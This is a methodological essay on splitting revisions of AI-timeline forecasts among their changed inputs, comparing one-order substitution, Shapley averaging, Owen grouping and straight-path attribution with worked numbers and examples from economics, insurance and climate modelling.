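The estimate assumes that the time remaining is proportional to the doubling time, though feedback and slowing growth in computing power would alter that relationship. It still suggests that the trend's effect is about half as large if the doubling time changes first.

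A forum commenter who made the same switch on the public version of the model got 2042, a much later date. The commenter did not say which parameters they started from, but they were almost certainly Lifland's. The project's website loaded those by default until early 2026, when the group replaced them with Kokotajlo's, and the switch gives 2034 with Kokotajlo's. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement cited 2031 as the date for the Automated Coder, so the switch added about 11 years with Lifland's parameters, compared with five with Kokotajlo's.

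One reason is that Lifland sets a higher requirement. He requires a time horizon of about 125 years for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo requires less. If every doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take n × T. If each doubling takes only a fraction r of the time of the one before, they take T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), which can never exceed T / (1 − r). With a first doubling of six months and r = 0.9, the times in years are:

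| Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential | Delay from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Six more doublings make the required time horizon 64 times longer. This adds 0.8 years if the trend is superexponential, because the last doublings are quick, but three years if it is exponential. The AI Futures Project's model also projects slower growth in computing power and staff in later years, which pushes long forecasts even later.

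The commenter's run can also be used to test the December split. If the attribution starts from the old model's exponential variant, which gives a date of September 2028, the change to a superexponential trend becomes a separate item and the total shift is 3.25 years.

If the change to a superexponential trend comes first, it moves the date 1.7 years earlier, to January 2027, and the other changes then move it 4.9 years later. If it comes last, the other changes move the date 13 or 14 years later, to about 2042, and the superexponential trend then brings it back by 10 or 11 years. The figures for the second order are approximate because the 2042 run was for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, but any resulting error is far smaller than the difference between the two orders.

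The four changes in the December list therefore delay the milestone by about five years only if time horizons grow superexponentially. For someone who expects exponential growth, the same changes would delay it by more than 13 years.

### When an input changes its meaning

Kokotajlo doubted whether he should have kept his other parameters fixed when he switched the trend. He was least sure about the required time horizon, because an exponential trend implied a different interpretation of time horizons.

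Under the interpretation he considers natural, an AI has a time horizon of one month if it is better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than a month and to hire a human for much longer ones. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite time horizon. Anyone who expects the trend to stay exponential needs another interpretation, under which AI can surpass human programmers with a finite time horizon. A requirement of 125 years chosen under the first interpretation may be far too high under the second.

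A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that an engineer does at most about ten years of uninterrupted software work in a career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. The physicist added that a time horizon of one month might even be enough. Kokotajlo replied that an exponential trend with a lower requirement was a reasonable view, and that the group had built the model to be able to represent it.

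The lower requirement would offset part of the delay from the exponential trend. Reducing it from 125 years to ten removes 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. Reducing it to one month instead removes 10.6 doublings, or about three and a half years. Each reduction would save more time if the doubling time were longer.

A hybrid run with an exponential trend and a very high requirement may therefore describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Crox's runs had a similar defect because his new training requirement depended on his new growth figures, but the modeller could recalculate the requirement from those figures. In this case, someone has to judge what the requirement should be under the new interpretation.

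The simplest remedy is to change the trend and the requirement together and report their combined effect. This doesn't show how much each contributed, but if the old requirement makes no sense with the new trend, their separate contributions may not be meaningful. The group's two-year item also combines the effects of two changes, diminishing returns and the smaller speed-up from early AIs. These effects probably overlap, because diminishing returns have less to take away if AI helps less.

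### Should forecasters use a fixed order?

Sequential substitution needs few runs, which matters if each run is a large simulation. The result is also easy to read, because each step starts from the date where the previous step ended.

Some orders are justified. If a forecaster learned one thing in January and another in March, and updated the model each time, the steps record how the forecast actually moved. Correcting a bug first also makes sense, since nobody intended the forecast that the faulty code produced. If a new input needs a new model structure, the structure has to come first.

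For most revisions, though, there is no clear reason to prefer one order, and the choice can determine which input looks most important. In the small model, algorithmic progress explains 26% of the change in one order and 60% in the other. A forecaster could favour a preferred explanation deliberately, or accidentally by following the order of the inputs in the code, and readers who see only the finished list could not tell that this had happened.

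If a report discloses the order of its changes, each figure accurately describes the effect of one step. Someone with the model can check the claim that "after we updated the parameters, weaker feedback added two years." Runs in only one order cannot support the broader claim that "weaker feedback explains two of the five years," which sounds like a fact about feedback in general.

A forecaster can check for this dependence on order by also running the sequence backwards, which takes three more hybrid runs when there are four changes. This gives both the first-in and last-in effects for the inputs at the two ends of the sequence, and a second figure for each input in the middle. If the two sets of credits differ by a year or more, a list rounded to whole years should show both. Close agreement suggests that order matters little, but the other 22 orders could still give different credits.

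## Averaging over every order: the Shapley method on a three-input model

A forecaster who updates the inputs in one order and then in reverse gets two sets of credits and usually has no reason to prefer either. The Shapley method uses every order and gives each input the average of its credits. With three inputs this takes little work, because all six orders use the same eight model runs.

### The eight runs

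In the small model, years to arrival equal G / (c + a), the orders of magnitude still needed divided by the combined yearly growth of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The eight combinations of old and new values give:

| Inputs at their new values | Calculation | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 0.5 | 24 |
| G | 9 / 0.5 | 18 |
| c | 12 / 0.7 | 17.14 |
| a | 12 / 0.8 | 15 |
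| G and c | 9 / 0.7 | 12.86 |
| G and a | 9 / 0.8 | 11.25 |
| c and a | 12 / 1.0 | 12 |
| All three | 9 / 1.0 | 9 |

An input's effect is the difference in the median between two runs that differ only in that input. Each input has four such effects, because it can change before the other two, after either one alone, or after both.

| Years earlier | First | Second | Last | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
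| G | 6.00 | 4.29 after c, 3.75 after a | 3.00 | 4.34 |
| c | 6.86 | 5.14 after G, 3.00 after a | 2.25 | 4.39 |
| a | 9.00 | 6.75 after G, 5.14 after c | 3.86 | 6.27 |
| Sum | 21.9 | | 9.1 | 15.0 |

The first-in effects sum to almost seven years more than the forecast moved, and the last-in effects sum to almost six years less. Physical compute has a larger effect than the requirement if each changes first, but a smaller one if each changes last. Their Shapley shares are nearly equal.

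### What the weights mean

For n inputs, the formula for the share of input i is:

share of i = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S and i) − M(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and s is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Those inputs can be arranged in s! ways, and the inputs that come after i can be arranged in (n − s − 1)! ways.

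With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 when an input changes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can change second, and 1/3 when it changes last. For algorithmic progress, this gives (9.00 / 3) + (6.75 / 6) + (5.14 / 6) + (3.86 / 3) = 6.27 years.

Weighting each input's four effects equally gives the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. The three values are 4.26, 4.31 and 6.19 years, which sum to 14.76 instead of 15. The Shapley values always sum to the total change because the effects in each of the six orders sum to 15, so their averages do too.

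### From games to models

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an evaluation, made in advance, of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a forecast revision, the players are the inputs, a coalition is a set of inputs that have changed, and its worth is how far those changes move the median date.

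The economist Anthony Shorrocks turned the Shapley value into a general method for dividing up a model's output, in work on income inequality that circulated in 1999 and appeared in a journal in 2013. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommends the method for economic models in general and describes it as underused. Credits in those models depend on order for the same reason as in timeline models.

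Audoly and colleagues also warn against turning shares into percentages when some of them may be negative. For example, Kokotajlo switched to an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time. Averaging his order with the estimate for the reverse order gives 3.8 years of delay for the trend and 2.8 years of acceleration for the doubling time, a net delay of one year. Saying that the trend explains 380% of the change would be correct but unhelpful.

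Researchers already use the method to explain past AI progress, though not revised forecasts. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compares older image-recognition systems with newer ones and averages over all six orders of three factors. Depending on the pair of systems, algorithms explained 25% to 70% of the improvement, computing power 30% to 55% and data 10% to 30%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that increased computing power contributed more than better algorithms.

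### Which axioms should a forecaster accept?

Three conditions for a reasonable split came up at the start: the shares add up to the total change, an unchanged input gets nothing, and the inputs' labels make no difference. The Shapley value meets all three, but so do cruder rules, such as giving G, c and a five years each because all three changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use a rule of this kind to show that the Shapley value is unique only because of a fourth axiom, additivity.

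Additivity means that if a modeller adds the outputs of two models, each input's share of the sum is the sum of its shares in the two models. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Additivity has some appeal for a forecaster who averages the dates from several models or scenarios, as Crox did, and would expect the attributions to average the same way. A forecaster with one model has little reason to care about it, because they never add the model's output to anything.

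Young (1982) gives a more persuasive argument for the same rule in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. He proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that adds up, ignores labels and satisfies strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an input's effect is at least as large in one revision as in another, whichever inputs have already changed, its share must be at least as large too. The proof needs just the weaker condition that an input's share depends only on its own effects. Equal division fails this condition, because a larger effect from another input could raise G's share even if every effect of G stayed the same. The condition seems natural for forecast revisions, since the evidence about G's contribution consists of runs with and without the new G.

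Young's proof covers games in which two groups of players always achieve at least as much together as they do separately. Overlapping inputs violate this condition. G and c save 11.1 years together, but their separate effects add up to 12.9. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, had the same problem with sources of income and found a derivation that does not need the condition. They set each input's share equal to the amount that a single function of the set of inputs falls when that input is removed. Only one such function makes the shares sum to the total, and its shares are the Shapley values.

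*Feature Importance* (2023) objects even to the adding-up condition, on the grounds that importance shouldn't be expected to be additive when inputs interact. This is a fair complaint about importance in general, but anyone who asks how many of the 15 years belong to each input has already assumed that the answers sum to 15. Someone who rejects that assumption can report first-in and last-in effects instead.

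All these proofs also take the hybrid runs as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness theorem does not specify what a model's output should be when some of its inputs are missing. Machine learning researchers have not agreed on an answer. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several answers and find that they can give very different results. Forecast revisions mostly avoid this problem because each missing input can be set to its old value. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley.

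### Moving all the inputs together

The Shapley method changes each input in a single jump. A forecaster could instead move all three gradually from their old values to their new ones. A tenth of the way along, G is 11.7, c is 0.32 and a is 0.23. At each small step, the forecaster credits each input with its own effect, then adds up each input's credits over all the steps. Interactions disappear because each is roughly the product of two changes, which is negligible when both changes are tiny.

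The idea comes from Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, who extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adapted it to neural networks under the name integrated gradients. The credit for input i is:

(new value of i − old value of i) × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂i) dt

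Here t is the fraction of the way from the old input values to the new ones, and the derivative ∂M/∂i is the model's sensitivity to input i at that point. Multiplying each input's change by the sensitivity at the old values gave 30 years in total, twice the true figure. Updating the sensitivities along the way removes this error.

In the small model, the sensitivity to G is 1 / (c + a), and c + a rises steadily from 0.5 to 1. The credit for G is therefore:

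−3 × ∫₀¹ 1 / (0.5 + 0.5t) dt = −3 × 2 ln 2 = −4.16 years

The other 10.84 years go to growth. Since c and a affect the date only through their sum, their shares are proportional to their increases of 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 4.34 years for c and 6.50 for a.

The Shapley shares were 4.34, 4.39 and 6.27, so two defensible averages disagree by up to a quarter of a year. They disagree far more in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output equals the smaller of two inputs that rise from zero to 1 and 3. On the straight path the first input is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley method gives each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Timeline models can contain such bottlenecks, as when a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run.

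Sundararajan and Najmi note that when inputs can vary continuously, infinitely many rules satisfy the four standard axioms, so each method needs an extra one. The straight path follows from proportionality, which requires inputs that matter only through their sum, as c and a do, to get credit in proportion to their size. The Shapley method follows from demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls when an input rises, a larger new value for that input cannot reduce its credit. A forecaster could reasonably want both properties, so adding axioms does not settle which method to use.

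One practical advantage of the straight path is that its intermediate points are believable forecasts. Halfway along, G is 10.5, c is 0.4 and a is 0.35, which gives 14 years. Someone half convinced by the new evidence could hold that view. But some changes, such as fixing a bug, have no obvious halfway point.

The path also depends on how the modeller expresses the inputs. Suppose the model has a single growth input, recorded as years per order of magnitude, which falls from 2 to 1. A straight line between those values has its midpoint at 1.5. If the input is instead recorded as orders of magnitude per year, the midpoint is 0.75, which equals 1.33 years per order of magnitude. G's share of the change is then 4.50 years instead of 4.16, although both versions of the model make identical forecasts. This is a serious drawback because some timeline models use growth rates and others use doubling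 times. The Shapley method avoids this problem because it uses only the old and new values.

### How many inputs are there?

The Shapley method also depends on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the inputs. If a modeller merges c and a into one input called growth, only two orders remain. G accounts for 6 years of the revision if it changes first and 3 if it changes last, so its share rises from 4.34 to 4.50 years even though the total revision is the same.

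The share changes because splitting growth into separate inputs lets some orders update G when growth is only partly updated. Dividing growth into ever smaller pieces pushes G's share down towards 4.16, its credit on the straight path. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for smooth models, cutting every input into many equal steps and applying the Shapley method to the steps gives a result that approaches the straight-path answer.

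A difference of 0.16 years hardly matters, but the effect can be much larger. Chantreuil and Trannoy give an example of three people with income from wages, capital and social allowances. The Gini coefficient of their total income is 0.203, and the Shapley contribution of wages is 0.049, or 24%. Merging capital and allowances into one source raises the contribution of wages to 0.091, or 45%. Shorrocks proposed in 1982 that a source's contribution should not depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes, and the Shapley value violates this condition.

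Forecasters choose whether to combine changes into a single input whenever they draw up a list. The AI Futures Project's two-year item for weaker feedback and Crox's growth input each combined several changes, and splitting either would change the Shapley shares of the inputs that weren't split.

The Owen value is a partial remedy. The modeller first sorts the inputs into groups, then averages only over orders that keep each group together. If c and a form one group, G must come before both or after both, which leaves four of the six orders. The shares are 4.50 years for G, 4.31 for c and 6.19 for a. The growth group's total is 10.50 years, the same as when growth was a single input. Splitting a into several kinds of algorithmic progress would not change G's share, provided they all stayed in the growth group.

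It would still change the share of c, because Owen's rule keeps an input's share fixed only when the division is within another group, as Chantreuil and Trannoy point out. The modeller also has to choose the groups. Grouping the requirement with algorithmic progress would make sense after an update like Crox's, in which the new figure for algorithms helped determine the new requirement. In the small model, that grouping gives G 4.26 years instead of 4.50.

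### Hybrid runs that nobody believed

Every run counts towards the Shapley average, including combinations that make little sense. One run changes only *a*, which combines fast algorithmic progress with slow growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on that combination. It estimates that two innovations account for 88% of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale. The first was replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, and the second was balancing model size and training data better. The paper finds that the gains from both depend on scale. If so, measured algorithmic progress would have been slower had computing power grown more slowly, and the 15 years this run gives is too short.

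Kumar and colleagues raise a similar problem in machine learning, where hybrid inputs can be unlike anything in a model's training data, so its output is close to a guess. A timeline model can compute an exact output for a hybrid, but the hybrid may describe a world that could not exist.

Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose giving up symmetry when one input is known to drive another, and averaging only over orders in which the cause changes before the effect. Requiring c to change before a leaves three orders and removes the doubtful run. It also reverses the ranking of the two growth inputs:

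| Years earlier | G | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, all six orders | 4.34 | 4.39 | 6.27 |
| Straight path | 4.16 | 4.34 | 6.50 |
| Owen, with c and a grouped | 4.50 | 4.31 | 6.19 |
| Only orders with c before a | 4.43 | 6.29 | 4.29 |

Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to causal assumptions as a significant limitation. It is also a useful warning for forecasters, because choosing which orders to allow moves the credits here by about two years, while choosing among the other three rules moves them by about a third of a year at most.

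The restriction suits changes that must come in a certain order, such as a new model structure followed by the parameters that need it. It works less well for linked growth rates, because it keeps the run that changes only c, which combines fast growth in computing power with slow algorithmic progress. If compute drives algorithms, that run is doubtful too. A better solution is to make the model calculate a from c, so that the modeller doesn't have to revise them separately.

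### The cost of using every order

Each additional input doubles the number of runs, so twenty inputs need more than a million. That would take too long if each run were a large simulation. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping inputs to reduce the number of runs.

The other standard approach is to draw some orders at random, run each one as a sequence, and average the credits. The estimated shares still add up to the total change. An order of n inputs needs n − 1 hybrid runs, so a hundred random orders of twenty inputs need 1,900. In the small model, the credit for input a has a standard deviation of about 2.2 years across the six orders, and with a similar spread a hundred orders would give a standard error of about 0.2 years. With ten inputs, sampling saves little, since a hundred orders need 900 hybrid runs and the exact answer needs 1,022.

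Pairing each order with its reverse works much better than drawing orders independently. In the small model, single orders credit a with anywhere from 3.9 to 9 years, but averaging any order with its reverse gives between 5.9 and 6.4, close to the exact 6.27. The other two inputs also come within a third of a year of their Shapley shares. Pairing helps because the later of two interacting inputs gets the credit for their interaction, and reversing the order switches which one is later. If inputs interacted only in pairs, averaging one order with its reverse would give the exact Shapley shares. With four changes, this takes six hybrid runs instead of 14, so a forecaster who has already run a sequence backwards as a check can average the two sets of credits and get a decent approximation.

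The straight-path method scales better with the number of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 evaluations for their neural networks, where each evaluation gives all the derivatives at once. Most timeline modellers would have to estimate the derivatives by changing each input slightly, one at a time, at every step, which takes about 220 runs for 20 steps and ten inputs.

### Does the average hide the interaction?

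Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging itself. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and each difference between two runs provides an explanation of that kind. For example, the last-in effect of a explains why the forecast is 9 years rather than the 12.9 it would be with the old figure for algorithmic progress. If a reader rejects the new figure and adds its Shapley share of 6.3 years back to the forecast, the result is 15.3 years, which matches none of the eight runs.

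Averaging can also produce the same shares in opposite situations. Suppose two changes each shorten a forecast by a year on their own, and making both also shortens it by only a year. The Shapley method attributes half a year to each. It does the same if neither change has any effect alone but together they shorten the forecast by a year. If one of the changes turned out to be a mistake, a forecaster would keep the new date in the first case and return to the old date in the second.

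Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists who used a popular software package for Shapley values. Many misunderstood the values, yet relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Readers of a forecast have less training and would probably do no better.

One reply is to publish the interactions beside the shares. In the small model, they are:

| Item | Years earlier |
|---|---|
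| G alone | 6.00 |
| c alone | 6.86 |
| a alone | 9.00 |
| G and c, interaction | −1.71 |
| G and a, interaction | −2.25 |
| c and a, interaction | −3.86 |
| All three, interaction | 0.96 |
| Total | 15.00 |

The largest overlap is between computing power and algorithms, even though they simply add up in the growth rate.

The Shapley method gives each input its own effect plus an equal portion of every interaction it takes part in, as a formula in Young's paper shows. G's share is therefore 6.00 − (1.71 / 2) − (2.25 / 2) + (0.96 / 3) = 4.34 years. Audoly and colleagues derive the same result for a model in which two variables are multiplied together, and each receives half of the product term. Dividing interactions equally is a convention. The model determines how large the interaction between G and a is, but not how to divide it between them.

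Publishing every interaction is impractical with many inputs, since ten inputs would need a list of 1,023 items. Even the 45 pairs would be a lot to read, although a forecaster could give only the largest few. The size of an interaction also depends on the other inputs. For example, G and a overlap by 2.25 years if c has its old value and by 1.29 years if it has its new one. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the axioms that single out the Shapley value for individual inputs don't single out one measure when extended to interactions. With three or four inputs, a forecaster can avoid choosing a measure by publishing all 8 or 16 runs, from which readers can calculate any effect they need.

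## The methods compared on the same data in economics and insurance

Crox's four runs are enough to compare the attribution methods on two inputs. Economists and insurers have compared these methods on hundreds of changes with three or four inputs each, so their results better indicate how often the choice of method would alter a conclusion. Like the small timeline model, their models multiply, divide and add inputs that all change at once.

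### Twenty-four orders for one change

Dietzenbacher and Los studied the rise in labour costs in 214 Dutch industries between 1986 and 1992 (*Técnicas de descomposición estructural*, 2005; first published in English as *Structural decomposition techniques*, 1998). They calculated each industry's labour costs by multiplying four inputs: labour cost per unit of output, technology (how much industries need to buy from one another), the level of final demand (purchases by households, governments, investors and foreign buyers), and the mix of products in that demand. They calculated the inputs' credits for all 24 orders in which the four inputs can be changed.

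In restaurants and bars, labour costs rose from 189 million to 416 million guilders. The inputs' shares of the rise were:

| Input | Lowest share | Highest share | Average of 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit of output | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Technology | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Mix of final demand | 37% | 53% | 45% |
| Level of final demand | 26% | 44% | 35% |

One order gives the mix of demand 53% and the level of demand 26%, so the mix looks twice as important. Another order gives them 37% and 44%, which reverses the ranking.

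The gap between an input's highest and lowest credit, as a percentage of its mean credit, averaged 31% across all the industries for the level of demand, 43% for labour cost per unit, 55% for technology and 60% for the mix of demand. In Crox's update, the gap was 48% for growth and 29% for the training requirement. In the small timeline model, it ranges from 69% for the requirement to 105% for physical compute.

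The gap tends to be wider when the changes are larger, because an interaction is a product of changes and so grows faster than they do. In the five industries where labour costs grew fastest, by 118% to 166%, the gap averaged 50%. It averaged 31% in the five with the largest increases in guilders, where costs grew by 32% to 58%. Timeline revisions can be large by this standard. Crox's update cut the wait for full automation, counted from 2025, from 15 years to about four.

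For the Dutch economy as a whole, the level of demand ranked first in every order, accounting for 60% to 69% of the rise in labour costs, and labour cost per unit ranked second, at 21% to 27%. Technology and the mix of demand each accounted for 4% to 7% and could not be ranked against each other from the data. Dietzenbacher and Los therefore recommend publishing the range of credits along with the average.

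Peter Rørmose Jensen of Statistics Denmark also reports that choices of method can affect the results and probably the conclusions. Statistics Denmark uses this kind of analysis to explain changes in energy use and carbon dioxide emissions.

### How well the shortcuts work

Dietzenbacher and Los also compared the average of one order and its reverse with the average of all 24 orders, for every industry and for both labour costs and imports. For each input, the credit from the two-order average was, on average across industries, between 99.6% and 101.1% of the credit from the full average. The standard deviation of this ratio across industries ranged from about one to eight percentage points, depending on the input.

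The same pair of orders gives a poor estimate of the range. For technology's effect on labour costs, the two orders covered less than half of the full range in 54% of industries, and all of it in only 13%. A forecaster who runs a sequence forwards and backwards therefore gets a good estimate of the average credits, but may underestimate how much order matters.

In the Dutch data, the sum of the first-in effects missed the actual change by an average of 25% for labour costs and 59% for imports, and the sum of the last-in effects missed by about as much. Averaging each input's first-in and last-in effects reduced the errors to 1.5% and 2.9%. In the small timeline model, these averages sum to 15.5 years, compared with an actual change of 15. Averaging takes only two more model runs than changing the inputs in one order and then in the reverse order, and it also gives readers the first-in and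 last-in effects. It is probably the best choice for a slow model with many inputs.

A sum that nearly matches the total can still give false confidence. Dietzenbacher and Los tested a related method that measures each input's effect with the others halfway between their old and new values, and its errors were even smaller. According to the abstract of *Structural decomposition techniques*, this might look like a solution but "only conceals the problem", because the results vary as much across the 24 orders as before.

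### A bond with three inputs

In *Profit and loss attribution*, Flaig and Junike applied one-at-a-time substitution, all six sequences and their average to a ten-year American corporate bond held by a European investor. Its price in euros is:

price = x / (1 + r + s)¹⁰

Here x is the exchange rate, r is the interest rate, and s is the credit spread, the extra interest investors demand because the company might default. The formula closely resembles the small timeline model, which also divides by a sum of inputs.

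Flaig and Junike attributed the bond's gain or loss in each year from 2003 to 2022. With annual data, one-at-a-time substitution left an average of 0.4 percentage points of the bond's face value unexplained. With monthly data, the amount attributed to an input varied across the six substitution orders by an average of 0.4 points for the exchange rate, 0.3 for the interest rate and 0.2 for the credit spread.

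The disagreements were much larger in some years. With quarterly data, one-at-a-time substitution left 2.4 points unexplained in 2020, and the contribution attributed to the exchange rate in 2022 varied by 1.9 points depending on the order in which the inputs were changed. A major timeline revision is probably more like these years than an average year, because several inputs change a lot at once.

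Flaig and Junike also show that a method can miss an input altogether. In their example, a European investor held the S&P 500, an index of American shares, in 2003. The investor protected the initial value against exchange-rate changes, but not later gains. The index rose from 880 to 1,110 while the dollar fell from €0.95 to €0.79, and the investment gained €181.70.

If the exchange rate changes first, its effect is exactly zero, because the protection covers the whole investment. If it changes last, it costs the investor €36.80, because the gains on the shares were unprotected. Averaging the two gives the exchange rate a loss of €18.40 and the shares a gain of €200.10. (The paper prints €20.45 and €161.25, which do not follow from its own formula.)

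Timeline models can behave the same way. Suppose a forecaster lowers the projected growth of computing power from 2030 onwards and also raises the training requirement. If the old forecast was 2028, the slower growth has no effect on its own, but it can add years once the higher requirement pushes the date past 2030. One-at-a-time substitution would attribute none of the delay to the slower growth.

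### Splitting a change into short periods

Insurers can reduce their dependence on order by dividing a year into shorter periods, attributing the change in each one, and adding up the credits. The small timeline model shows why this helps. Suppose the requirement G falls steadily from 12 to 9 orders of magnitude while total growth rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.0 a year. G's credit, in years, is then:

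| Number of steps | G changes first in each step | Growth changes first in each step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 3.81 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 4.29 | 4.04 | 0.25 |

Each time the number of steps doubles, the difference between the orders halves. Both columns approach 4.16 years, G's credit on the straight path.

Using shorter periods helped less for the bond. Going from annual to daily data reduced the unexplained part of one-at-a-time substitution only from 0.4 points to 0.3, probably because market prices fluctuate instead of moving smoothly. For a fluctuating price, cutting the period to a quarter of its length only halves the typical movement. The interaction of two such movements is then a quarter as large, but there are four times as many periods, so the total barely shrinks if the inputs tend to move together.

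Averaging over all the orders within each period makes the credits add up to the total change, but they still depend on the length of the periods. In 2022, the exchange rate's average credit varied by one point across annual, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily periods. Monthly and daily credits differed by less than 0.2 points in every year, so Flaig and Junike recommend averaging over all orders within monthly or shorter periods.

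Splitting the change into short periods also requires knowing the path the inputs took. In the table above, G and growth change together at a steady pace. However many steps the modeller used, G's credit would be 3 years if growth had made its whole change before G started to move, and 6 years if G had moved first. For a bond, market data show the path the inputs took, so the modeller can follow it in small steps instead of choosing an arbitrary order.

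A timeline revision usually has only two dated versions, so all the inputs jump at once. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) studies attribution over infinitely short periods and finds that it is easier to compute than averaging over all orders, provided that the inputs don't jump simultaneously. A modeller can still draw a straight line between the two versions, but that line is an assumption about how the forecaster's views changed.

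Some inputs have a recorded history, such as the time horizons measured for each new AI. However, attribution requires the values that the forecaster believed at each date, including those for judgement-based inputs such as the training requirement. A forecaster could record these values by saving every input each month, even without publishing a new forecast. The AI Futures Project's updates in 2026 provide a few intermediate dates, but the group also changed its model during the year, so some steps would need a separate item for the change in the model's structure.

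### A climate model revised over 25 years

The climate economist William Nordhaus had a problem much closer to a timeline forecaster's. He had revised his long-range model many times and wanted to know which revisions had changed its results. The model, DICE, combines projections of the economy and the climate. One of its outputs is the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) compares the 1992 and 2017 versions. Between them, the social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $4.54 to $30.98 in constant dollars.

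Nordhaus started with the 1992 version, which still ran on modern software, and introduced the revisions one after another. He published the percentage change at each step. Applying those percentages in his order, starting from $4.54, gives the dollar amounts:

| Revision, in order | Change at this step | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Initial economic output | +36% | +1.6 |
| Initial emissions and concentrations | −1% | −0.1 |
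| Damage function (harm done by warming) | +59% | +3.6 |
| Productivity growth | +15% | +1.5 |
| Emissions per unit of output | −9% | −1.0 |
| Utility function (value placed on future consumption) | +47% | +4.8 |
| Climate model | +8% | +1.2 |
| Carbon cycle | +66% | +10.7 |
| Climate parameters | +2% | +0.5 |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 0% | 0.0 |
| Everything else | +13% | +3.6 |

The percentages sum to 236%, but the social cost of carbon rose by 582%, because each percentage applies to the result of the previous step. Compounding them gives a 6.8-fold increase, which matches the published totals.

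The dollar amounts depend heavily on the order in which the revisions are applied. The damage function and the carbon cycle raise the total by similar percentages, but the carbon cycle adds three times as many dollars because it comes later, when the total is larger. If each revision had the same percentage effect in any position, moving the damage function to the end would raise its contribution from $3.6 to $11.5, and moving the carbon cycle to the beginning would lower its contribution from $10.7 to $3.0. Percentages are therefore the better way to report this split. Timeline forecasters could similarly report the percentage by which each input lengthened or shortened the remaining wait, although percentages can depend on order too.

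Nordhaus acknowledges that the split is somewhat ambiguous because the revisions are interdependent, but argues that most of them "come in a natural order", so the results probably don't depend much on the order. He arranged the revisions logically rather than chronologically. For example, he put the conversion to 2010 dollars at the start, though he had made it late in the model's history.

This argument justifies choosing one order, but it does not show that another would give similar results, and Nordhaus published results for only one. He also notes that the new utility function changes the effect of productivity growth, so at least those two revisions interact.

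The split also depends on which output the modeller chooses. Revising productivity growth raised the social cost of carbon by 15% for 2015 and by 252% for 2100, although the revisions and their order were the same in both cases. Similarly, each input's share of a shift in the date of the Automated Coder may not be the same for a later milestone.

### Testing a second order

Barrage and Nordhaus later revised DICE again in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. They changed its carbon and climate modules and its discount rates, among other things, and the estimated social cost of carbon rose considerably. The discount rate determines how much less a dollar of future damage counts than a dollar of damage today.

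In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) built a new model and explained in three steps why its estimate was higher than that of the DICE model. New projections, a new climate model and a new discounting method raised the estimate from $44 to $59 (11% of the total increase). New damage estimates raised it to $80 (15%), and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185 (74%).

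They also published the result with the lower discount rate and DICE's old damage function, which was $152. This makes it possible to reverse the last two steps:

| Dollars added | Damage changes first | Discount rate changes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New damage estimates | 21 | 33 | 27 |
| Lower discount rate | 105 | 93 | 99 |

The discount rate contributes the most in either order, so the main conclusion of Rennert and colleagues holds. The damage estimates' contribution is less certain, at 15% of the total increase in one order and 23% in the other. They raise the social cost of carbon by 36% if they change before the discount rate and by 22% if they change after it. Nordhaus's percentages could also depend on the order.

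The $44 comes from a single run of DICE, while the other figures are means of 10,000 simulations. This difference may account for some of the $15 increase in the first step, from $44 to $59. Rerunning DICE with uncertain inputs would have separated this effect from the effect of the new projections and climate model.

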